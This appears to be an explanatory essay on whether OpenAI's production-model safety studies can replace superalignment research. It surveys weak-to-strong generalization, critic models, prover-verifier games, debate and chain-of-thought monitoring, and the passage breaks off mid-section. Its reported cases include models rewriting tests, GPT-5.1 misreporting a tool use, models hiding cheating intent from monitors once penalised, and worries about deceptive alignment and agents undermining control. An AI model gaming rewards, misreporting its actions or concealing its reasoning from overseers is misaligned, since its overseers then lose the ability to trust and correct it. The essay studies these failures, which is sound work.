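# Can safety studies of production reasoning models replace superalignment research?

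## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of its working methods depend at some point on a person judging whether a system's output is good. The superalignment problem is how to make an AI system do what people intend when they can no longer reliably judge its work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed a Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve that problem and dissolved it in May 2024. Much of the alignment research OpenAI has published since then studies misbehaviour in the models it trains and releases. People in the field disagree about whether this work can replace superalignment research.

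### Where human feedback stops working

Developers steer today's language models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, human evaluators rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from the Superalignment team, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call the procedure very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

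Suppose an engineer asks a model for a twenty-line function. A reviewer who reads it and runs it on a few inputs will nearly always rate it correctly. Now suppose the engineer asks for a change across an entire codebase. Burns and colleagues imagine a million lines of extremely complicated code, where people could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. The reviewer can still skim the change, run the tests, ask the model to explain the design, and give a rating. But her rating now measures how good the change looks to someone who has checked a small part of it.

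Training on such ratings can go wrong in an ordinary way. The reviewer may prefer a flawed version of the change to a sound one when the flaw is in a file she never opened and the flawed version has tidier comments and a more confident explanation. Training then reinforces whatever produced the flawed version. Errors like hers do not average out as random slips would, because they are concentrated in the cases that are too hard for her. Burns and colleagues call such errors "instance-dependent" and consider them much harder to correct than uniform noise.

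The developer could avoid the bad ratings by training only on small changes that the reviewer can check, but must then hope that good behaviour on small changes extends to large ones. The reviewer, who could not rate the large changes in training, cannot test the model on them afterwards either, because they have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer known independently of the overseer. A failure on large changes could therefore go unnoticed and uncorrected.

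This example requires only a capability gap, meaning that the system is sufficiently more able than its overseer at the task at hand. With a superintelligence, the gap would be wide on almost every task. Other assumptions might then fail too, according to a footnote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of its superalignment team: models might stop generalising well once in use, or might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training. If a model did undermine supervision, its code would be hard to review partly because the model had made it so.

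### The Superalignment team, 2023–2024

OpenAI published the announcement on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. They aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human level that does alignment research with little human help, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

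The company also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It expected many teams to contribute, with the new team as its "chief basic research bet". The wording did not specify how much of the 20% the new team itself would get, or when.

In the same 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. It also expected to study many superalignment problems through experiments on the models available at the time. Burns and colleagues did this when they tested weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Both kinds of research use experiments but differ in what the experiments are meant to represent, so "theory against experiment" describes the dispute poorly.

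Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, within days of each other. Leike explained his departure in public posts, quoted by Fortune (2024). He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had at times struggled for compute.

OpenAI gave a different account of the team's end, saying that it was folding the group into its wider research work in order to meet its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company dated the start of this change to "weeks ago", which would put it before the two resignations. Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across other groups, and all three companies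 argued that safety work belongs throughout a company rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

The fullest reporting on the compute pledge comes from Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Six anonymous sources told him that the team never received anything close to 20%. It drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra graphics processors between budgets. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant a fifth of the compute every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second interpretation, a small allocation in the first year would not by itself break the promise. The refused requests are harder to reconcile with the promise, and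 they fit what Leike said under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was reassigning them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, answered Leike in a joint statement, which is reproduced in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They wrote that nobody can imagine every future scenario, and that the company therefore needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That is a fair reading of the statement's emphasis, but Altman and Brockman also listed scalable oversight (methods that help a weaker overseer judge work it could not judge unaided) among the hard problems still to solve, and promised safety research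 on "different timescales". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports further changes to OpenAI's safety staff since then, some of them disputed.

### Reasoning models and the studies built on them

In the same months of 2023, OpenAI was also starting to succeed at training reasoning models. These are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up this training came in mid-2023.

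In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. The score can come from human ratings, software tests or the known answer to a mathematics problem. OpenAI writes in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that models trained this way learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Pachocki wrote that by September 2026 they could operate computers and carry out research projects.

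The written reasoning gives safety researchers a new source of evidence. In chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, a person or another model reads it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

Training by score also has a characteristic failure called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training or test score in a way its designers did not intend. A model told to make failing software tests pass might rewrite the tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a stranger case, which the company calls "calculator hacking": GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, raises a larger worry in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*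 (2026). Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thinks this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He adds that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

A production-linked study is safety research whose models, data or incidents come from systems that a company is training for use, uses internally or has released. Evidence from training runs, internal use and public use has different strengths.

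Researchers can change one factor in training and compare the resulting models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies questions of this kind, examining the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It measures two stand-ins for monitorability, which it calls imperfect: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and how controllable its chain of thought is.

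Internal use gives a company long working sessions in an environment it knows well. In its work on simulated deployment, OpenAI used 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 agents to estimate how coding agents built on the next model, GPT-5.5, would behave inside the company.

Public use offers far more variety. The same project analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI says the method complements adversarial tests and targeted analysis of rare risks but does not replace them. This compares the method only with other ways of testing current models, so it leaves open whether such studies could replace superalignment research.

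### Three senses of "replace"

"Replace" can mean three different things in this dispute, and it is possible to accept one while rejecting the others.

In one sense, production-linked studies replace superalignment research if they take over its people and compute, which can be checked against staff lists and budgets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. Goldman's list of departures includes five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper. But Kokotajlo also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so not all of the team's research stopped when the team ended.

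"Replace" can also mean that production-linked studies answer the same question as superalignment research. Research on GPT-5.1 would do this if developers learned from it how to supervise a system whose work they cannot judge. A company could move all its superalignment researchers to production-linked studies without finding that answer. Researchers could also find it by accident, in a project that nobody had labelled superalignment.

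The remaining possibility is that superalignment research is no longer needed. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), written just after OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, considered two ways this might be true: OpenAI had already worked out how to make arbitrarily intelligent systems safe, or it had concluded that it would never build dangerous ones. Salib, a law professor, thought this implausible because Sutskever and Leike, whose work would have become obsolete, could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, though this is an inference from only two people's careers.

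Later statements from inside the companies are more direct. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes Pachocki as writing in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at rival company Anthropic, said the same month that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The question could also become less urgent if developers kept the capability gap between superintelligence and people small. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting that gap. Developers would have to set such limits when deciding what to build, since studying existing models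 could not provide them.

### The two positions

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, makes the most uncompromising case for learning from real systems. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers found metal fatigue, required inspections and moved on to the next fault without a grand theory of why aircraft crash. OpenAI is more cautious. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, it favours studying safety empirically and treats safety as the shared work of many teams, but says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

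Those who favor studying production models argue that alignment failures become visible when real systems do real work, and that researchers cannot foresee most of them without observing those systems. They also argue that developers who find and fix the failures of each generation of models learn what they need for the next.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers Decker with a story. Slow, dim demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He learns to flatter them and hand in passable work. The demons are content with the results, so they plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength.

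The opposing view is that evidence from production models comes from a period when overseers can still catch bad work. Once they cannot, a system that has learned to satisfy them may look the same as one that does what they intend. Overseeing systems whose bad work they cannot catch therefore needs its own research, done before those systems arrive.

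## What did superalignment research do, and what did it find?

In 2023 nobody could run an experiment on an AI system much smarter than its overseers, because no such system existed. According to Burns and colleagues, earlier researchers had either studied that case through theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the day, which left out the difficulty of supervising a smarter system. To include that difficulty in experiments, the Superalignment team set up a capability gap that it could measure right away, for instance between a small language model and a large one, and tested which training methods still worked across it. The team knew the correct answers even where the weaker party did not, so it could measure how wrong the weaker party was.

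### Aligning a helper first

The team planned to have its automated alignment researcher do most of the work of aligning superintelligence. Leike called such a system an "alignment MVP", after the minimal viable product in software, the simplest version good enough to use. People may never find a complete solution to alignment unaided, but Leike argued that they do not have to if they can build a system about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, because it could work faster than those experts and try far more ideas at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since tested early systems of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

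The argument depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research produced by a machine. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If he is wrong about alignment research, people could not pick out the machine's good proposals, though they would have the same trouble with proposals from human colleagues. He also accepted that a system able to run alignment experiments could probably run other machine learning experiments, so it might speed up building more capable systems as much as aligning them.

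Aligning the helper is also a superalignment problem, though a smaller one. Burns and colleagues expected the first model that could automate alignment research to be superhuman in some important respects, so human feedback would probably not be enough to align it. They assumed the gap between humans and this model would be moderate, perhaps a factor of ten thousand in effective computing power, and that somewhat superhuman models would exist long enough before superintelligence to finish the alignment research.

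To train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, OpenAI proposed scalable oversight and research on how models generalise to tasks nobody can supervise. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structure inside models, and to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team's first paper, from December 2023, dealt with generalisation. Burns and colleagues put a small model in the place of the human overseer and a large model in the place of the superhuman system. Their procedure has three steps:

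1. They train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor, and they use it to label a fresh set of questions, mistakes included.
2. They train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student, which never sees the correct answers in this training.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

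Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The paper's measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

A student that merely matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero. At 100%, the supervisor's mistakes have cost nothing.

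Burns and colleagues reasoned that the student could outperform its supervisor, even though training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, because a large pretrained model has already learned a great deal about the task. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and the model can use what it learned in pretraining where the labels are wrong.

They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students almost always beat their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when it was very wide, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker than the student, but it was close to zero for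 the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when the gap was small.

The reward-modelling result is the most troubling of the three because developers use reward models to turn human judgement into a training signal. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

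They also looked for ways to improve the student. The most successful was a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues write in their summary on OpenAI's website that GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training when the gap between supervisor and student was small, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

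In chess, results improved when the researchers trained a series of gradually larger models, with each one labelling data for the next. This bootstrapping resembles OpenAI's plan to align ever more capable systems in turn, but it brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences, which raised the share of the performance gap recovered by 10 to 20 points. They reached 30 to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment, so an overseer without those answers could not do the same.

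### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The experiment depends on the student not learning to imitate its supervisor too well, but there were signs of imitation. When the gap between the two was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied those errors less than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to copy.

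In an appendix, Burns and colleagues made it trivial for the strong model to copy the weak model's answers by adding a line to every question that stated them. Average PGR fell from roughly 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with plain training, and from roughly 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This result deserves about as much attention as the headline figures, because a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, whereas the GPT-4 models had no comparable training in predicting GPT-2's answers. The researchers listed this first among the differences between their set-up and the real problem, and said it may have inflated their results.

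Their other main worry was that the students had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, and could be harder to draw out. They partly tested this with image recognition, using a strong vision model that had learned from pictures without category labels. The weak supervisor, an older network named AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. The strong model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. So, at least with images, a student can outperform its supervisor even if its pretraining included no category labels.

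Burns and colleagues measured only how accurate the reward models were. They did not carry out the last step of training, in which an assistant learns from the reward model and reward hacking can occur, and they left it to future work to test whether the reward models would remain reliable during that step.

They also discussed how to choose such experiments. They wrote that if a method helped with current models, that would be some evidence of real progress, and they proposed trying to align GPT-4 using only GPT-3-level supervision. But they thought empirical alignment researchers commonly made the mistake of prioritizing usefulness today over resemblance to the future problem.

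Later researchers have asked why weak-to-strong generalization happens and how to get more of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that the supervisor and student know different things. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and end at 75% if each is right where the other is wrong. The paper examines this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. If this explanation is correct, a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student has little to teach it, and developers would benefit less from using similar models to oversee one another.

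*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. A classifier trained on one set of science questions worked to some degree on other subjects, including mathematics, and on other difficulty levels. This transfer matters because an overseer would need the classifier most on unfamiliar problems. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites many other follow-up studies, including one on data shifts and one on misleading patterns in data.

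### Critics for human reviewers

Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor, which weak-to-strong training does not do. OpenAI published two papers on scalable oversight by members of the Superalignment team in mid-2024, after the team had ended.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and a piece of code and writes comments on what is wrong with the code. Training a critic with human feedback requires people to rate its critiques, which is hard for people who cannot find the bugs themselves. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that a model had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several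 critiques of the altered code, knowing what the critiques should have caught. As is usual in training with human feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. For naturally occurring bugs in model-written code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. The researchers estimated that a larger model without the special training would need about thirty times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT.

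The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic raised a problem, a human reviewer read the critique, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique rated them as poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because it had picked out suspicious answers while the unaided reviewers looked at answers in general, though finding suspicious answers is much of what an overseer needs help with.

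CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also raises more false alarms. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. This is the paper's best evidence that people and models can do better together.

McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code, not changes that ran across several files, and they say their set-up does not represent the agents expected in future. They also did not train an assistant on the improved ratings to see whether it behaved better. They assumed it would, but warned that critics may have consistent biases, which training could pass on to the assistant.

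### Provers and verifiers

A developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary by training a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and strange, and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they were with solutions written before this training.

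Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round, they first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then train the prover in two roles. They reward it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do. They add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

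The game succeeds if it meets two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, both conditions hold if and only if the players reach an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first. Real language models can only approximate this.

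Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. When it had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, new attackers could not fool it within 8,000 training steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, some attackers still succeeded until the fourth round. The helpful prover grew more accurate, and by the end people could judge its solutions about as well as those of the original model. It remained less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed.

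The method needed a size gap between the prover and the verifier that was neither too large nor too small. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The verifier stopped becoming more robust when the two were the same size. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak to verify. If so, the method would help people keep up with somewhat stronger systems but fail once the gap exceeded some unknown size.

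The method also needed correct answers for every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that models trained to write checkable solutions where answers are available would keep doing so where answers are unavailable, but they used only one dataset and did not test this. They also thought it unwise to put much training pressure on a model's working notes, since that might encourage the model to hide its intentions. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

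### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, before the Superalignment team existed. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Part of the appeal is a proof, summarised in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time, so the judge could get reliable answers to questions far too hard for her to answer alone.

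Actual debaters may be unable to play optimally. Suppose one debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater breaks the claim into many smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor within a certain range, and only one of these is false. The other debater may know that the number is not prime but be unable to identify the false claim, because that would require factoring the number. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claim is false either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

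*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the second debater give a probability for each smaller claim instead of identifying the false one. The paper proves limits on how far obfuscation can distort those probabilities. This is an advance on the 2018 theory, but the proof holds only under certain mathematical conditions, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models come close to meeting them.

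Experiments on debate have mostly compared it with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges found that judges did better with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the human studies, many of the judges' errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Kirchner and colleagues note that an earlier study found no benefit for judges short of time, and that this line of work relied mainly on questions about a story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. A judge facing a superhuman system would lack ability rather than information, so quoting the right passage to her might not help.

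Newer studies have varied the judge's ability directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge gives a stronger model better reward labels after hearing a critic than after consultancy or after seeing the answer alone, and concludes, as its title says, that debate helps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models resolve their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that the best form of oversight may depend on how weak the overseer is, which would make it risky to choose one by testing it on capable judges.

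In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how an overseer's chance of success changes as the capability gap between it and the model it oversees grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger player and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. When the gap is 400 Elo points, the weaker player ordinarily wins about one game in eleven. They also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. OpenAI's plan for reaching superintelligence in stages has the same structure.

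Engels and colleagues calculated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, given a gap of 400 points in general ability between the overseer and the system. The rate was 13.5% in Mafia (a party game in which some players hide their role), 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further for stronger systems. The estimates depend on simplified games and on the models of the time, and better methods could raise them. But even 51.7% is far too low to rely on with a system that could do serious damage.

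### Overseeing a system that may hide things

Burns and colleagues assumed in their alignment plan that pretrained models would have no long-term goals and so would not be deceptively aligned, that is, would not merely pretend to share their developers' aims. Their weak supervisor made mistakes because it was less able, and the student had nothing to gain from those mistakes. A system with aims of its own might learn which mistakes its overseer makes and exploit them in its work. The paper offers no evidence that high PGR with such a student predicts good oversight of such a system, and its appendix on easy imitation gives some reason to doubt it.

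The sneaky prover comes closest to filling this gap. It learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker verifier model would accept, and training against it improved the verifier. But the researchers told the prover when to be sneaky, rewarded it for being wrong, and had the correct answer to every problem, so they did not have to find out whether a model was deceiving them. OpenAI's 2023 plan to train misaligned models and run the entire set of safety methods on them would have been a harder test, but none of the team's three papers discussed here reports such a test.

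*FormalJudge* (2026) tests how well AI judges detect deception by AI agents. It pairs judges and agents from the same model family, ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, on a benchmark with six types of deception. Letting the judge reason for longer did not reliably help, because its reasoning could not expose a coherent fabrication. Results improved when the judge extracted individual facts from the record of the agent's actions and a conventional logic program checked whether those facts were consistent with the rules. With this method, even the smallest judge was accurate about the largest agents, and the advantage over ordinary AI judges grew with the size of the agent. However, the logic program can check only the facts it receives, so an agent could still avoid detection by keeping the incriminating fact out of its record or misleading the small model that reads it.

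## What does a model's written reasoning reveal about its misbehaviour?

In most of the experiments described so far, the weaker party judged only the work the stronger model submitted. With a reasoning model, an overseer can also read the chain of thought, where the model sometimes states outright that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, reports that models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when misbehaving. An overseer who reads such a sentence knows where to look, even if she could not have found the hack in the code by herself.

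### Why OpenAI leaves the reasoning unsupervised

In the earlier example, a model can rewrite failing software tests instead of fixing the program. Suppose the grader checks only whether the tests pass. The model then gets the same score whether or not it writes "I'll just change the tests" before changing them. Training gives it no direct incentive to leave that sentence out, and may even reinforce writing it if planning in words helps raise the score.

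Now suppose the grader also reads the chain of thought and deducts points for any plan to cheat. The model can avoid the deduction by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. The second outcome leaves the developer worse off than before, because the model still cheats but its chain of thought no longer shows it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the unsupervised chain of thought "a private space", in which reinforcement learning does not punish the model for what it writes. By contrast, when an ordinary chat model is told to "think step by step", its reasoning is part of the answer and has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to chains of thought, and that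 it already monitors them to detect reward hacking and to watch agents working inside the company.

Other developers have received similar advice from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, they prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It does not recommend that companies publish the raw text, since they might then feel pressure to clean it up.

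The lack of a penalty explains why bad intent can appear in the text, and Korbak and colleagues give a reason why some of it may have to. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model writes a token (a word or piece of a word). A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes something down and then reads it. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. People can usually read this text because models first learn from human writing. Korbak and colleagues call these two claims together the "externalized reasoning property".

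On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, not because it needs to. Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour there, but the tendency is less dependable than a need, and further training could remove it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each.

### What the text can leave out

The externalized reasoning property guarantees only that a model writes out some of its reasoning on a hard task, and the written part could leave out whatever is incriminating. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. Some harmful actions also take little reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues expect this to matter more as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

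A developer who leaves the chain of thought out of the grade still puts some pressure on it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can change the reasoning too. A penalty on length encourages the model to skip steps. Even careful use of a monitor could affect the reasoning over time. If developers use one to find and repair training tasks that models can exploit, they will tend to fix only the hacks that show up in the text, and the rest will survive into the next training run.

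Korbak and colleagues do not want a permanent ban on grading the reasoning. They think such grading, known as process supervision, might make models reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Supervising those tasks is the superalignment problem, so an absolute rule protecting the chain of thought could preserve one method of oversight by ruling out another.

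### Reward hacking and the penalty on bad thoughts

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found reward hacks on coding tasks during the training of a frontier reasoning model, using a weaker language model as the monitor. Korbak and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour when it reads the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions.

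This result matters to the dispute over superalignment because the monitor was weaker than the model it oversaw, and the evidence came from a real training run. The monitor could detect a plan to cheat because the stronger model had written it in ordinary language, and spotting a written plan is much easier than finding the cheat in the code. But the researchers could measure how well the monitor worked only because they had another way to tell which solutions were hacks.

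They then penalised the model in training for the bad thoughts the monitor found. This could hide the model's intent while it continued to cheat, as in the example of the rewritten tests. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites the paper with several others for the general finding that training a model directly against a monitor can make it less monitorable. Kirchner and colleagues gave much the same warning in 2024.

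A developer can therefore use the monitor to find misbehaviour, but cannot safely use its alarms as a training signal. Once training has penalised the model for setting off alarms, it may set off fewer because it cheats less, or only because it writes about cheating less.

### A score for monitorability

A developer who catches hacks in one training run still can't tell whether the next model's reasoning will be as informative. OpenAI researchers built a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Its 13 evaluations, in 24 environments, test whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, either misconduct, such as deception, or something innocent, such as which method the model used on a mathematics problem.

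The researchers did not require the chain of thought to be faithful, that is, a complete record of the computation behind the answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model doing long multiplication that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4". A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring fails when the relevant information is missing or the monitor cannot understand it.

The evaluations are of three kinds:

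- In an intervention test, the researchers change one thing in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. If this changes the model's behaviour, the monitor should find the reason in the chain of thought.
- A process test uses tasks that have only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
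- An outcome-property test uses a feature of the result that the researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

Each kind of test needs ground truth. The researchers know what they changed, which routes exist, or whether the program cheats, and they score the monitor against that knowledge. If no person could judge the work, they could still add a hint and see whether the monitor noticed, but they might be unable to list the valid routes or tell whether the result was a cheat.

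The score is called g-mean², and it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

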